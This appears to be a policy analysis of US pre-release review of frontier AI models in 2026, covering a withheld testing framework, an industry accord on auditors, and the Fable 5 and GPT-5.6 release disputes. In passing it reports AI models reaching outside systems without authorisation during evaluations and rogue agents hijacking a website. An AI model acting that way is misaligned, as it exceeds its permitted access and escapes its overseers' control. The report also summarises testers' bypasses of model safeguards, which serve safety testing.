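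The scheme's scope may explain which firms were invited. People familiar with it told Politico that it would cover only American developers' top products and exempt cheaper models, according to Semafor's column. If so, a foreign developer could release a model as capable as any covered one without a US review. A cheaper American model just short of the top would also go unreviewed, much as under the White House commitments of 2023. Coverage could therefore be low even if every invited firm took part.

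The framework was still unpublished on 10 September. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that companies did not have to disclose their participation and that nobody had to publish the results. Asked about the secrecy, a White House spokesperson said officials did not intend to "broadcast" material to everyone merely because it was unclassified, according to TechRadar's *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*.

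Some secrecy is reasonable. A published benchmark would let developers train their models to do well or badly on it, and detailed results could help attackers. Homeland Security News Wire's *The White House's Secret AI Testing Framework Threatens Trust and Innovation* agrees, but argues that there is no reason to hide the definition of a covered model or the general criteria. The FDA publishes what it asks of crop developers without revealing their trade secrets, so an agency can usually separate the rules of a review from the contents of a submission. A cyber threshold may be harder to describe safely than a food-safety summary, though the order already describes it in general terms.

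### The lawsuit and the withheld records

The non-profit Protect Democracy requested the framework in August under the Freedom of Information Act, and on 1 September it sued four parts of the executive branch. Writing for the group, Allen (2026) claims in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* that the government is now choosing which companies can release their products. The order's text doesn't support that claim, since it leaves the decision with the developer. Allen's claim that the government influences which customers get early access is better supported, because officials help to choose the trusted partners.

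The two sides reached an agreement in September on what the government would look for. But on 30 October the administration declined to produce the key documents, as The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026), on a small site that follows AI disputes, summarises the government's letter and its list of what it withheld. The list has 30 records with a total of 60 pages:

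- a seven-page document dated 31 July, called "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models";
- a seven-page draft of an executive order on AI security, dated 24 May;
- 28 messages to AI companies, 46 pages in all, naming the trusted partners that officials had cleared for early access to a covered model.

The government argued that disclosure could gravely damage national security and that it couldn't separate out any part for release. This is hard to reconcile with the spokesperson's remark in September, which implied that some of the material was unclassified. The government also argued that the framework fell under an exemption for presidential communications and internal deliberations, although officials had been calling the text final since August. Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on these claims.

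The messages on the list are dated from 25 June to 17 September, so officials were clearing partners five weeks before they finished the framework. This means at least one model counted as covered by late June, and companies were cooperating before they had seen any final rules. The government also said it took the partners' names from confidential customer lists that companies had submitted, so the developers apparently proposed their own customers and officials approved some or all of them.

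The 28 messages are evidence of participation, but they could concern two releases or many, so they don't show how many companies or models were involved. They also don't show whether anyone tested the models before release. Protect Democracy had also asked for records of the scheme's legal authority, and the government offered only the draft order from May. The request also covered a clearinghouse called GOLD EAGLE, but the list includes no terms for it. GOLD EAGLE is presumably the clearinghouse that the June order required the Treasury to set up for sharing information about software vulnerabilities.

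### The accord of 29 September

The government's next agreement with the industry relied on private auditors. On 29 September, President Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Its formal title is "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", according to Yeni Şafak's *Trump signs 'Super Intelligence' safety accord with tech CEOs*. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes four layers of control that each company should have:

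1. Internal controls monitor a model's abilities and behaviour during training and after release, including cyber, biological and chemical risks. They should also keep models from hacking or entering computer systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that someone fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator makes the same check.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from the internal team and the auditor, and sees that the company acts on them.

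The reference to models entering other systems came after Anthropic had disclosed four cases in which its models reached outside systems without authorisation during evaluations. OpenAI and Meta had also disclosed incidents of their own.

The accord covers more dangers than the June order, which concerns only hacking, but it provides for a different kind of check. The auditor assesses whether a company's controls work and need not test each model before release, so a company could satisfy the accord without any outsider examining a particular product. The closest precedent is the outside certification that Responsible Care added in 2005, which had no discernible effect on pollution or accidents. The comparison isn't exact, because the accord's auditor must assess whether controls work as intended, which is harder than determining whether a company has them.

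The accord also lets each company choose its auditor. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the text names no common auditor or testing method. Two companies could therefore both report a clean audit after examinations of very different depth.

The signatories promised to meet regularly to agree on standards, which might narrow such differences. But competitors that set rules together may violate antitrust law. Law firm Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) reports that plaintiffs have already filed antitrust suits over the companies' alleged coordination to slow AI development. Fear of such suits may make AI companies as reluctant to discipline one another as the members of Responsible Care were.

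### The dates set in December

On 3 December officials met the six companies to discuss how to carry out the accord, with SpaceX listed in place of xAI. The broadcaster CNA reported several dates that the White House had announced. All were still in the future, so they are targets rather than evidence of compliance.

| Date | Target | What an outsider might see |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team and hire an external auditor | The auditor's name, if the company gives it |
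| 31 December 2026 | Announce a process for internal controls, including checks on models' access to outside systems | The announcement |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for controls in place | The standards, if the companies publish them |
| 31 January 2027 | Hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance | A statement that the committee met |

The dates improve on the accord, which had none. But the Seoul deadline required companies to make something public, and only one of the four targets, the announcement of a process, does the same. The wording on the board committee is also softer, since companies "will aim" to have it meet by the end of January.

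None of the targets is a finished audit, so a company can meet all of them before its auditor has examined anything, much as software firms filed key-recovery plans in 1997 without a product to show. The first audit reports will be better evidence, especially if an auditor criticises the company that paid for the audit.

The companies may also have met some of the targets without the accord. Crowell & Moring point out that many AI developers already have internal safety teams, that Illinois now requires safety audits, and that California has passed laws on validating AI auditors. If all six companies have an auditor by January, it will be hard to tell how many hired one because of the accord rather than state law.

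### Evaluators inside the companies

Two of the signatories had made a further promise earlier in September. In his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to hosting embedded outside evaluators. Sam Altman of OpenAI pledged to match this, according to the news agency ANI.

An embedded evaluator works inside the company over a long period, whereas CAISI usually receives a particular model for a particular test. Embedding an evaluator could close two gaps in pre-release testing. The evaluator could see a model before staff began using it widely, while OpenAI's outside testers finished only after staff had done so. The evaluator could also notice if the company changed a model after its official test.

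An evaluator may hesitate to report bad news if the company can dismiss them at will or must approve what they publish. To show that it has kept the promise, a company would need to name the evaluators and disclose when they started, what they can see and whether they can publish without its approval. CNA's account of the December meeting lists auditors still to be hired but doesn't mention embedded evaluators, so it doesn't show how far either company has got.

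### What an outsider can verify

Outsiders can confirm that most of the agreements exist because NIST announced them and the White House released the accord, but the later steps of a review are much harder to check.

Public knowledge of submissions depends mostly on what developers choose to disclose. CBS News reported that Altman said OpenAI had submitted its flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, to the government. He had good reason to say so, because it made the company look careful. A developer that withheld a model from review would have no reason or duty to disclose that. Public statements will therefore tend to make submission look more common than it is.

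Outsiders usually can't check how long a developer waited between giving officials a model and launching it either, because only the launch date is public. If a developer launches on 30 June, the government might have had the model for 30 days or for three. Outsiders also can't tell whether the version on sale is the one officials tested.

Whether developers correct the faults that CAISI finds is the hardest part of compliance for the public to observe. The public sees no sign of a fault that has been fixed, and it learns of one that was ignored only when someone exploits it, if at all. CAISI could publish its conclusions after a launch, once the developer had dealt with the worst problems, but ABC News reported that by November CAISI had stopped publishing its research.

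The government and developers could fix most of this without revealing what the tests contain. For each model, either could publish the dates on which testers received it and finished testing, and whether the released version was the one tested. The agencies could also publish totals, such as how many covered models developers had released and how many of those the government had seen before release. The NSA gave out such totals for cryptography papers, and Kenneth Robinson did so for drugs sold without clearance.

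## June 2026: two AI releases under government pressure

Two releases in June 2026 left a fuller public record than most, because officials and companies argued over them openly. Anthropic declined to withdraw a model it had just released, so the government used export law against it. Two weeks later, OpenAI agreed to limit a model before releasing it.

### What testing came before the release

On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Claude Fable 5 was for the general public. Its safeguards sent riskier requests about hacking, biology and chemistry to an older, weaker model, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to selected cyber defenders and infrastructure companies. Anthropic had shown an earlier Mythos model to a limited group in April, warning that its ability to find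 software flaws made wider release too risky.

The sources conflict on whether the US government saw Fable 5 before its launch. TechSpot wrote that it launched with "no pre-brief", a week after the June order requesting early access from developers. But Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says that the US government, UK AISI, private organisations and the company's own staff spent thousands of hours in total attacking the safeguards in the weeks before launch.

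Xander Davies, who leads UK AISI's red team, wrote on launch day that his colleagues had found a way past the safeguards within a few hours of getting access and had extended it over two more days of testing. SiliconANGLE's *White House forces Anthropic to disable new frontier models* (2026) quotes his post. At least some of that testing must have happened before the public release, and it apparently didn't delay the launch.

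The evidence for American testing comes mainly from Anthropic, which didn't name the agency in its statement or say how long the agency had the model. Both accounts could be true if officials tested the safeguards under an older agreement but Anthropic made no formal submission under the new order. The order's detailed framework wasn't due until August, and a 30-day review that started when the President signed the order would have ended in July.

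The launch probably didn't surprise officials. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* cites several sources who said the government had made clear to Anthropic that this release would be the order's first test case.

### The request to withdraw Fable 5

Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, found a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, reportedly raised the problem with the administration on Thursday 11 June. Hindustan Times' *90-min ultimatum, tense calls, wellness retreat*, which relays reporting by Politico, says Jassy was answering a request for feedback. Jeffrey Kessler, head of BIS, later told a House committee that the government's decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on its own evaluation of the risks (S&P Global, 2026).

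Officials spent much of Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 voluntarily. Anthropic's Dario Amodei joined three calls with senior officials, including Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. He argued that they had misunderstood the problem.

The two sides disagree about what Anthropic refused to do. David Sacks, who co-chairs the President's council of science advisers, wrote that Amodei declined a White House request to fix Fable 5 or take it down. A source close to Anthropic told Fox Business that the first call included no details, only a request to take the model down within 90 minutes, and that the company never refused to fix anything.

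Fable 5 was still available when the government's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m., so both accounts are consistent with Anthropic having refused to withdraw the model that day. The claim that Anthropic refused to repair it is much less certain. A person close to the company said officials first tried to reach Amodei around noon and that he joined them about an hour and a quarter later. If those are Washington times, the two sides had about four hours to discuss a technical fault before the letter came. They also disagree about whether officials were truthfully told that he was at a wellness retreat.

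NDTV's *Inside 24-Hour Talks That Led White House To Act* reports that an unnamed White House official called the controls a last resort after "begging them for hours". To Anthropic, those talks looked like an ultimatum with little evidence behind it.

### How a rule on foreign access stopped the whole product

The government used an "is informed" letter, which BIS can send to tell one company that it now needs a licence for a particular export. BIS doesn't have to publish a draft rule or invite comments first. Kessler said BIS also doesn't need formal approval from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review ordinary licence applications. Officials had previously used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China (Rozenshtein, 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*).

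Anthropic's letter applied to both models and had worldwide effects for three reasons:

1. It required a licence before any foreign person could have access, whatever their country.
2. Under the "deemed export" rule, giving controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's home country. The letter therefore covered users in American cities and Anthropic's own foreign employees.
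3. The requirement took effect at once, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time.

Anthropic could comply only by turning both models off for everyone, which it did within hours. The encryption export rules of the 1990s had left companies free to sell in the United States, but an online service that doesn't know its customers' nationalities can't easily separate domestic and foreign markets. A developer that had already checked its customers' identities might have kept serving Americans.

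The letter's legal basis is doubtful. It relied partly on a power to impose interim controls on emerging technologies, and partly on a rule against exports that might help military intelligence in countries such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls the use of these powers against every foreign person unprecedented. The law firm also points to BIS advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, under which remote use of software was not an export. In January 2026 the House passed a bill to extend export law to remote access, which suggests its members thought BIS lacked this power.

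Rozenshtein's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, an essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog, compares a model with ordinary software. The deemed-export rule covers source code, which programmers can read, but not the object code that computers run, even though a skilled person can laboriously reconstruct source code from object code. Someone who queries Fable 5 sees neither its code nor its weights. The government could reply that a user who asks enough questions can train a rival model on the answers, a process called distillation. Rozenshtein also suggests that some answers could themselves count as controlled technology if they helped someone develop a cyberweapon. He considers the legal basis plausible but doubts that it justifies a ban on all foreign access.

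On 23 June an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the directive. If that case ends without a ruling on these questions, the next company to receive such a letter will have to decide whether to obey it without knowing if it is lawful.

### The dispute over the danger

A senior official blamed the controls on Anthropic's "recklessness" in responding to the flaw. Administration officials also said that Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that gave access to the full hacking abilities of Anthropic's more advanced model. Sacks compared the result to a working cyberweapon.

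Anthropic published its reply, *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), on 30 June. It had repeated the tests from Amazon's report using less capable models. Several of them, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same software flaws. In one case Fable 5 had also shown how to exploit a flaw, and all eight other models that Anthropic listed could do the same. Anthropic concluded that the bypass gave access only to routine defensive work that the safeguards blocked as a precaution.

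If that is right, withdrawing Fable 5 took almost nothing away from attackers. But these tests covered only the tasks in Amazon's report, and officials may have worried about what else the same method could unlock. Anthropic says the method unlocked nothing that other models couldn't do, but this is the company's assessment of its own product.

Some outsiders agreed with the company. *Lessons Being Learned with Fable* describes an open letter whose signatories argued that other available models had similar abilities and that the restriction would weaken American defenders while doing little to constrain their adversaries. The R Street Institute, a think tank that opposed the controls, quotes a security researcher who had read the findings and thought Amazon's team had asked only what "normal defenders" would ask.

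UK AISI's results are less favourable to Anthropic. Davies reported "substantial progress" towards a universal jailbreak, a method that unlocks a wide range of harmful abilities. Anthropic said that no tester had found a complete one, which is compatible with his claim. But the progress he reported suggests that the safeguards might have failed more seriously if testers had done more work.

The government's own technical assessment could help settle the matter. When a member of Congress asked who had done the assessment, Kessler pointed to CAISI. Yet Anthropic says CAISI's researchers tested both the original and the improved safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". This is only Anthropic's summary of the researchers' view, which they may have formed after the controls began. Outsiders can't easily check, because officials reportedly told CAISI in early June to stop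 publishing its evaluations, according to Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it*.

The two sides were also partly arguing about different things. Anthropic defended its safeguards, while the charge of recklessness was largely about how it had responded by phone. Anthropic could have been right that the flaw was minor and still have dismissed officials' concerns too quickly.

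### The return of the models and the price of it

On 26 June Lutnick allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners". The version with fewer safeguards came back first because the government could vet a short list of users. According to Capacity (2026), the partners were about 100 American agencies and companies. The permission also covered foreign employees of those organisations and of Anthropic. Lutnick didn't specify in his letter how many partners there would be or how officials chose them, according to a report relayed by GovCon Wire.

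Fable 5 took longer to return. At that point it still needed approval from the Pentagon and the NSA, although other agencies had agreed to its return (Axios' *Powerful Anthropic model, Fable 5, on track to return soon*). The Commerce Department withdrew the controls on 30 June, after 18 days, and Anthropic restored public access the next day.

By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that watches for dangerous requests. It blocked the method in Amazon's report in more than 99% of cases, but it also stopped more harmless requests during ordinary coding. Anthropic also made four commitments to the government:

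1. It will give officials early access to models that materially advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and to their safeguards. Its own technical staff will help with the tests.
2. It will quickly tell officials about significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, and let them test the new safeguards it builds in response.
3. It will set up teams for joint research and provide computing power for government tests.
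4. It will work with the government and other companies towards a common voluntary standard for security and evaluation.

The June order is limited to hacking, but Anthropic's promise of early access is broader. Anthropic didn't say how many days officials would have, or whether it would delay a release if they found a serious fault. It also left unclear which models "materially advance" the frontier.

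In his letter withdrawing the controls, Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the licence requirement if Anthropic failed to keep its commitments. No statute compels Anthropic to give officials early access, but the company knows that it could lose the ability to offer the product if it breaks its promise.

### OpenAI holds back GPT-5.6

While Fable 5 was offline, OpenAI was preparing its next model family, GPT-5.6. Two White House offices asked the company to release it first to a small group of government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) describes this as the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch. Lutnick also spoke to OpenAI's Sam Altman to make sure that all the relevant agencies had tested and approved the model.

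OpenAI agreed, and on 26 June it opened a preview to about 20 companies. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) said the company had merely shared the participants' names with the government, but Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reported that officials had approved them. OpenAI had expected a staggered launch but not such tight limits. It said that this kind of process kept good tools from users and cyber defenders, so it should not become the "long-term default", but that cooperating was the quickest way to a broad release.

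The general release followed on 9 July.

| | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Government contact before release | Tests of the safeguards, by Anthropic's account | About a month of previews |
| What officials asked for | Withdrawal of Fable 5, three days after release | A limited launch, before release |
| Company's response | Kept Fable 5 available | Agreed |
| Legal power used | Export-control letter | None |
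| Access under the restriction | Nobody at first, then about 100 organisations for Mythos 5 | About 20 companies |
| Length of the restriction | 18 days until the government lifted the controls | 13 days from the preview to general release |

OpenAI judged GPT-5.6 to be below its "Critical" level for hacking. In tests on two web browsers, the model's strongest version found flaws but didn't produce a complete working attack by itself. A source told Axios that officials stepped in because the model had "Mythos-like" capability.

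### How much the threat explains

The most obvious explanation is that OpenAI complied because it had seen what happened to Anthropic. That motive could be strong. At the joining condition's invented figure of $10 million for each day of delay, a 13-day wait would cost a firm $130 million, ignoring any income from the preview. If the firm risked an 18-day ban costing $180 million by refusing, it should comply only if it thought the ban was at least 72% likely. For a 90-day ban costing $900 million, a chance of about 14% would be enough. Fable 5 was still offline when OpenAI agreed, and nobody could be sure when it would return.

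But OpenAI had been showing officials its model since before Anthropic's suspension, according to a source who spoke to Axios, so the letter to Anthropic can't have started that cooperation. It may, however, have persuaded OpenAI to accept the limit of about 20 customers.

The requests also differed greatly. Officials asked OpenAI to delay most of its sales for what OpenAI expected to be a few weeks, but they asked Anthropic to withdraw a product within 90 minutes. When Anthropic's models became unavailable, developers' automated work stopped partway through, and companies rushed to find replacements. A company could reasonably accept a limited launch and refuse a sudden withdrawal even if it took both threats equally seriously.

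Both companies had also filed confidentially to sell shares to the public. Bove (2026) notes in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that open hostility with the administration could obstruct Anthropic's plans. A company about to seek investors has a reason to settle quickly with a government that can switch off its main product, so both firms could be unusually cooperative for a few months.

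The government's motives are uncertain too, and they matter because a threat encourages cooperation only if firms believe cooperating will keep them safe. A source cited in *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) said the controls were partly a response to suspicions that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. The White House said it had first threatened Anthropic with export controls weeks earlier, over access for a foreign organisation with ties to the Chinese Communist Party (Axios, *They screwed us*, 2026). If Chinese access was the main reason for the controls, a better response to Amazon's report might not have saved Fable 5.

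Others suspected a political motive. The Pentagon had declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk in March, after the company refused to let the military use its models for mass surveillance or autonomous weapons. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the June controls, but Sacks denied any connection. The later request to OpenAI is some evidence that officials had not singled out Anthropic, although they treated OpenAI more mildly.

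If Anthropic's account of the testing is accurate, the company let the US government examine Fable 5's safeguards before launch and still lost the product three days after launch. Other developers might conclude that early access offers little protection. They might also decide to take officials' calls more seriously, which seems to be the lesson the administration intended.

Officials also skipped intermediate sanctions, going from telephone calls to an order that shut down both models in a single day. Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, argues that the United States has no trusted process for evaluating such risks and no proportionate remedies when it finds one. A formal repair deadline or a temporary limit on certain users would have shown whether Anthropic would comply under less pressure.

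### Later releases

In July, Kessler extended the threat to other companies. Asked what would make the next company come forward, he told the House committee that firms now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal" if they didn't follow the path in the June order. The order had disclaimed compulsory licensing, but a developer that heard his answer would have reason to treat the government's review as more than a request.

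The earliest withheld messages about trusted partners date from the day before both the GPT-5.6 preview and the partial return of Mythos 5, so they probably concern one or both releases. The last came more than two months after GPT-5.6 became generally available, so officials were still approving early customers then.

Altman said that OpenAI had submitted GPT-6 Astra for review, and the White House reportedly asked to put US agencies ahead of British testers. Both suggest that American review continued after the June disputes, but neither shows how long the reviews took or whether they changed a release.

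Companies have also promised reviews that may cover other releases, but these promises don't prove that a review happened. Anthropic's June commitment would cover Claude Fable 5.1 if the model materially advanced the frontier in areas relevant to national security. Google DeepMind's agreement with CAISI provides for pre-release evaluations, which could include one of Gemini 4 Argon.

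## Arguments for voluntary and for compulsory review of AI models

After the government forced Fable 5 offline, critics on the left and the right described American review of AI models in nearly the same words. The Center for American Progress, a progressive think tank, called it de facto licensing that is voluntary "in name only". Juan Londoño, a technology analyst at the libertarian Cato Institute, called it a "licensing system in disguise" in *The White House’s Approach to Frontier AI Might Be Worse Than an “FDA For AI”* (2026). Some people want to replace it with a system in which officials can only make requests, while others want a law that lets officials block a release.

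### The case for voluntary review

Governments can set up a voluntary scheme faster than they can make binding rules. President Trump signed the order on frontier models on 2 June, and *US in talks with AI companies over voluntary standards for new models* (Stan, 2026) reports that officials were negotiating benchmarks and release timelines with companies by early July. By contrast, the US Health Secretary asked for compulsory notice of food ingredients in March 2025, and companies are unlikely to have to comply before August 2028. Speed justifies starting with a voluntary scheme but not keeping it permanently. Britain's Dunlop committee, for example, reviewed drugs under a voluntary scheme while the government prepared a law.

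Voluntary schemes are also easier to change. In the *Washington Examiner*, Londoño warned that rigid rules could smother AI before anyone fully understands its benefits. A law that named a particular hacking test might be out of date within a year. Congress could avoid this by requiring firms to submit their models and letting an agency choose the tests. But that added discretion would make it easier for the agency to favour some firms over others, and Londoño also worries about how officials use discretion.

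David Sacks said in June that an "FDA for AI" could cause the United States to lose the AI race to China, because the country was only six to nine months ahead and "every month counts" (Fox Business' *Ex-White House ‘AI czar’ warns US could lose AI race to China*). If he is right about the lead, a one-month delay would use up 11% to 17% of it, and a three-month delay 33% to 50%.

That loss would not necessarily grow with each model. If every American model came out a month late, the lead would shrink by one month in total, unless waiting also slowed work on the next model. A delay might even protect the lead, since Chinese developers can't train their own systems on the answers of a model they can't use. Sacks called the cut from 90 days to 30 a "game changer" because companies could comply without delaying new models, according to MLex's *White House advisor Sacks calls 30-day review period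 'game changer'* (2026). If so, a compulsory 30-day review wouldn't have to delay them either, which makes his argument stronger against long reviews than against compulsory ones.

The remaining argument is that officials could use approval to punish companies they dislike. Londoño thinks the risk is especially high for AI because people use it to produce speech. When Trump signed the June order, Londoño warned that letting officials help choose a model's first customers could "open the door to potential weaponization" (Tom's Hardware, *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*). Ten days later the government imposed export controls on Anthropic. The two were already in a dispute, but Sacks denied that it was connected to the controls.

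But Londoño wants Congress to pass a law that limits what officials can do, not to leave the present scheme as it is. He considers FDA-style approval deeply flawed, but thinks it has advantages over the White House's informal process, because a regulator set up by Congress would have to decide on technical grounds, publish its reasons and hear appeals. He overstates his case when he says that an established process "guarantees due process", because he also accuses the FDA of imposing extra reviews for political reasons. Still, the danger he describes comes from unchecked discretion, which officials can have under a voluntary scheme as much as under a compulsory one.

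Londoño is more favourable to self-regulation. In October he called the accord on private auditors "in many ways a positive step" (*The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, 2026).

### The case for compulsory review

According to an analysis in Just Security, a voluntary scheme can't "bind the developer who would rather not be bound". Anthony Aguirre, head of the Future of Life Institute, welcomed the June order but said the government must also have the power to block the release of systems that pose an unacceptable risk to national security (Geo News (2026)). The order doesn't give officials that power.

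The US government did stop Fable 5, as defenders of the order could point out, but only after the launch. Export controls would do little about a model whose weights were already on the internet.

David Robinson, who recently resigned as a leader of OpenAI's safety team, said of the September accord that voluntary promises are "no substitute for hard law". He told the Associated Press, in a report published by KSL, that the accord gives companies a lot of freedom and that new generations of models now arrive within weeks of each other. This pace makes it harder to rely on goodwill. If a developer releases six models a year and has a 95% chance of submitting each one, the chance that it submits all six is about 74%. With five such developers, the chance that all 30 models reach the reviewers is about 21%.

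More than a dozen advocacy groups, including the Future of Life Institute, Consumer Reports and Public Citizen, asked Senate leaders in September for mandatory standards and independent audits. In their letter, published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), they complained that companies had not been fully open about losing control of unreleased models. In the spring, for example, rogue OpenAI agents had hijacked a German website, and company officials kept this quiet for weeks after learning of it, according to The Business Times' *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules*.

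A legal duty to submit models before release would not have prevented that episode, because the agents caused it from inside the company. A legal duty also does not make companies candid. The elm-tree experiment in Montana broke a binding rule, and the EPA could do little about it. A law would need inspectors, protection for whistleblowers and penalties large enough to deter violations.

Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a former adviser to the Federal Trade Commission, went further and told the Associated Press that self-regulation had consistently "failed to work". Her claim fits AI companies' poor scores for red-teaming and their abandoned promises to pause, but it isn't true of every industry, since British drug makers mostly kept their promise to the Dunlop committee.

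Graham Steele, a former Treasury official, added that a company may put pressure on evaluators it employs or hires. A government tester doesn't need the company's fee but may face pressure from politicians, which is Londoño's concern. A law could reduce both risks by giving testers secure funding and fixed terms, and by requiring them to publish their reasons.

### The companies' own calls for a law

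In June, Sam Altman said that the voluntary order "gets the balance right". On 9 September, OpenAI asked Congress for mandatory rules before the end of the year. The rules it proposed included common testing standards, independent assessment and incident reports. Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*, reported that they also included "pre-deployment evaluation gates". The company also endorsed four California bills, some of which it had previously lobbied against, according to NDTV's *In Shift, OpenAI Calls For US Regulations On Most Powerful AI Models*.

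Critics close to the White House say the companies want rules that will protect their dominance and raise costs for smaller rivals. But OpenAI asked for rules that would cover only the few companies that build the most powerful models, so most small competitors would avoid those costs. The proposal's larger weakness is that it would not restrict open models, whose weights anyone can download.

Anthropic has drafted its own bill. Politico reported the details in October, and CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* summarised them:

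- Developers would have to test their frontier models, disclose what they found and have independent evaluators examine the models periodically.
- The developer could pay the evaluators, but not in a way that depended on the result.
- Evaluators who found an imminent risk of the kinds the bill lists would have 72 hours to tell the Commerce Department.
- The department could then ask a federal judge to suspend the model. No other part of the government could do so.

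The risk would have to involve a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that evades its developer's control. It would also have to threaten more than $1 billion in damage, or death or serious injury to more than 50 people.

Anthropic has an obvious interest in this bill, under which officials could not have shut down Fable 5 with a letter, but that doesn't make it a bad design. The Cato Institute's *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* supports a clear threshold, a judge's approval and a burden of proof on the government, while accepting that such checks would slow an urgent response. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called the bill "pretty reasonable" but weaker than a rival House bill. Anthropic's preferred bill also appears to leave a gap, because evaluations are periodic and a developer might launch a new model between them.

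### An "FDA for AI"

The comparison with drug approval came partly from the White House. In May, the economic adviser Kevin Hassett said future models might go through a process and be released "after they've been proven safe, just like an FDA drug", according to Encode, an AI safety group.

Researchers had already been studying the idea. Work on it includes the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safe Before Sale* (2023) and Carpenter and Ezell's *An FDA for AI?* (2024). *Certified Safe* (2024) sets out a full approval process, modelled mainly on how the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies new types of aircraft:

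1. A developer that plans to use more than a set amount of computing power asks permission to train a model. It describes the model, its expected abilities and its security.
2. During training, the regulator lists what the developer must demonstrate before release, and the developer plans an experiment for each item.
3. After training, the regulator checks the results of those experiments.
4. If the model passes, the regulator states how the developer may deploy it and which precautions must continue.

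*Certified Safe* argues that certifying advanced AI models could work because few companies can afford to train them and those companies all develop them in much the same way. It also cites the FAA's record, with only two deaths in American commercial aviation since 2010 despite more than ten million flights a year. Certification doesn't account for all of that safety, since pilot training, maintenance and decades of crash investigations also contribute. Engineers also know a good deal about which tests predict aircraft failures. *Certified Safe* lists the lack of equally reliable tests for AI among its main unsolved problems.

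Another difficulty is that if reviewing an AI model took as long as the FDA's review of a drug, the developer would often have replaced the model before the review ended. FDA experts take six to ten months to review a drug application, while OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra about eight weeks after GPT-5.6 became generally available.

Approval doesn't have to take that long. The 1938 drug law gave the FDA only 60 days to refuse a drug. Congress could adopt a similar rule for AI, allowing developers to release a model 30 days after submitting it unless the regulator objects. This would give the regulator the blocking power Aguirre wants and limit the delay that worries Sacks. But an understaffed regulator would let models through because it ran out of time.

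A drug company also gains little from a drug it can't sell, whereas an AI company can use an unreleased model to write software and do research. A rule that applied only at release would not cover that use. *Certified Safe* lists unauthorised internal use as one form of non-compliance, and its process begins before training, partly to prevent theft.

### Testing the comparisons

Supporters of compulsory review can cite the NIH's rules on recombinant DNA, which covered all such research at any institution that received NIH funding for it. But the US government has no comparable leverage over AI companies that raise their money from investors. Opponents can cite encryption, where American controls became harder to justify as foreign firms sold similar products. But one mathematician can design a cipher, whereas a leading AI model cost more than $100 million to train by 2024. Fewer people can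 therefore supply a substitute for an AI model, at least until somebody publishes a model's weights.

The table compares these fields on eight conditions that affect whether firms comply.

| Condition | British drug review, 1964 to 1971 | Recombinant DNA in companies | Encryption in the 1980s and 1990s | Frontier AI in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of developers | Dozens of large firms | Roughly 130 in 1987 | At least 40 firms | A handful |
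| Can outsiders see a breach? | Usually, since firms had to tell doctors about a drug | Seldom | Often, for products on open sale | They see launches, but not skipped tests or internal use |
| Gatekeeper | Doctors, whom officials could warn | The FDA, for medicines | Export officials | Export officials, on doubtful legal grounds |
| Reviewers' skill | Medical experts, using firms' own data | Expert national committee, but firms' own committees did most reviews | High at the NSA | Expert on hacking, but reliable tests are scarce |
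| Cost of a month's delay | Modest | High in a race for a discovery | Near zero for papers, higher for products | High if rivals keep selling |
| Change after release | Little | Little, since most reviews covered experiments | New versions | Frequent updates to models and safeguards |
| Copies nobody can recall | No, firms could withdraw a drug | Possible if an organism escaped | Yes, once somebody published the code | Yes, once somebody publishes the weights |
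| Foreign developers | Many, but they needed the British market | Largely outside the NIH's reach | Sold rival products freely | Can release models without US review |

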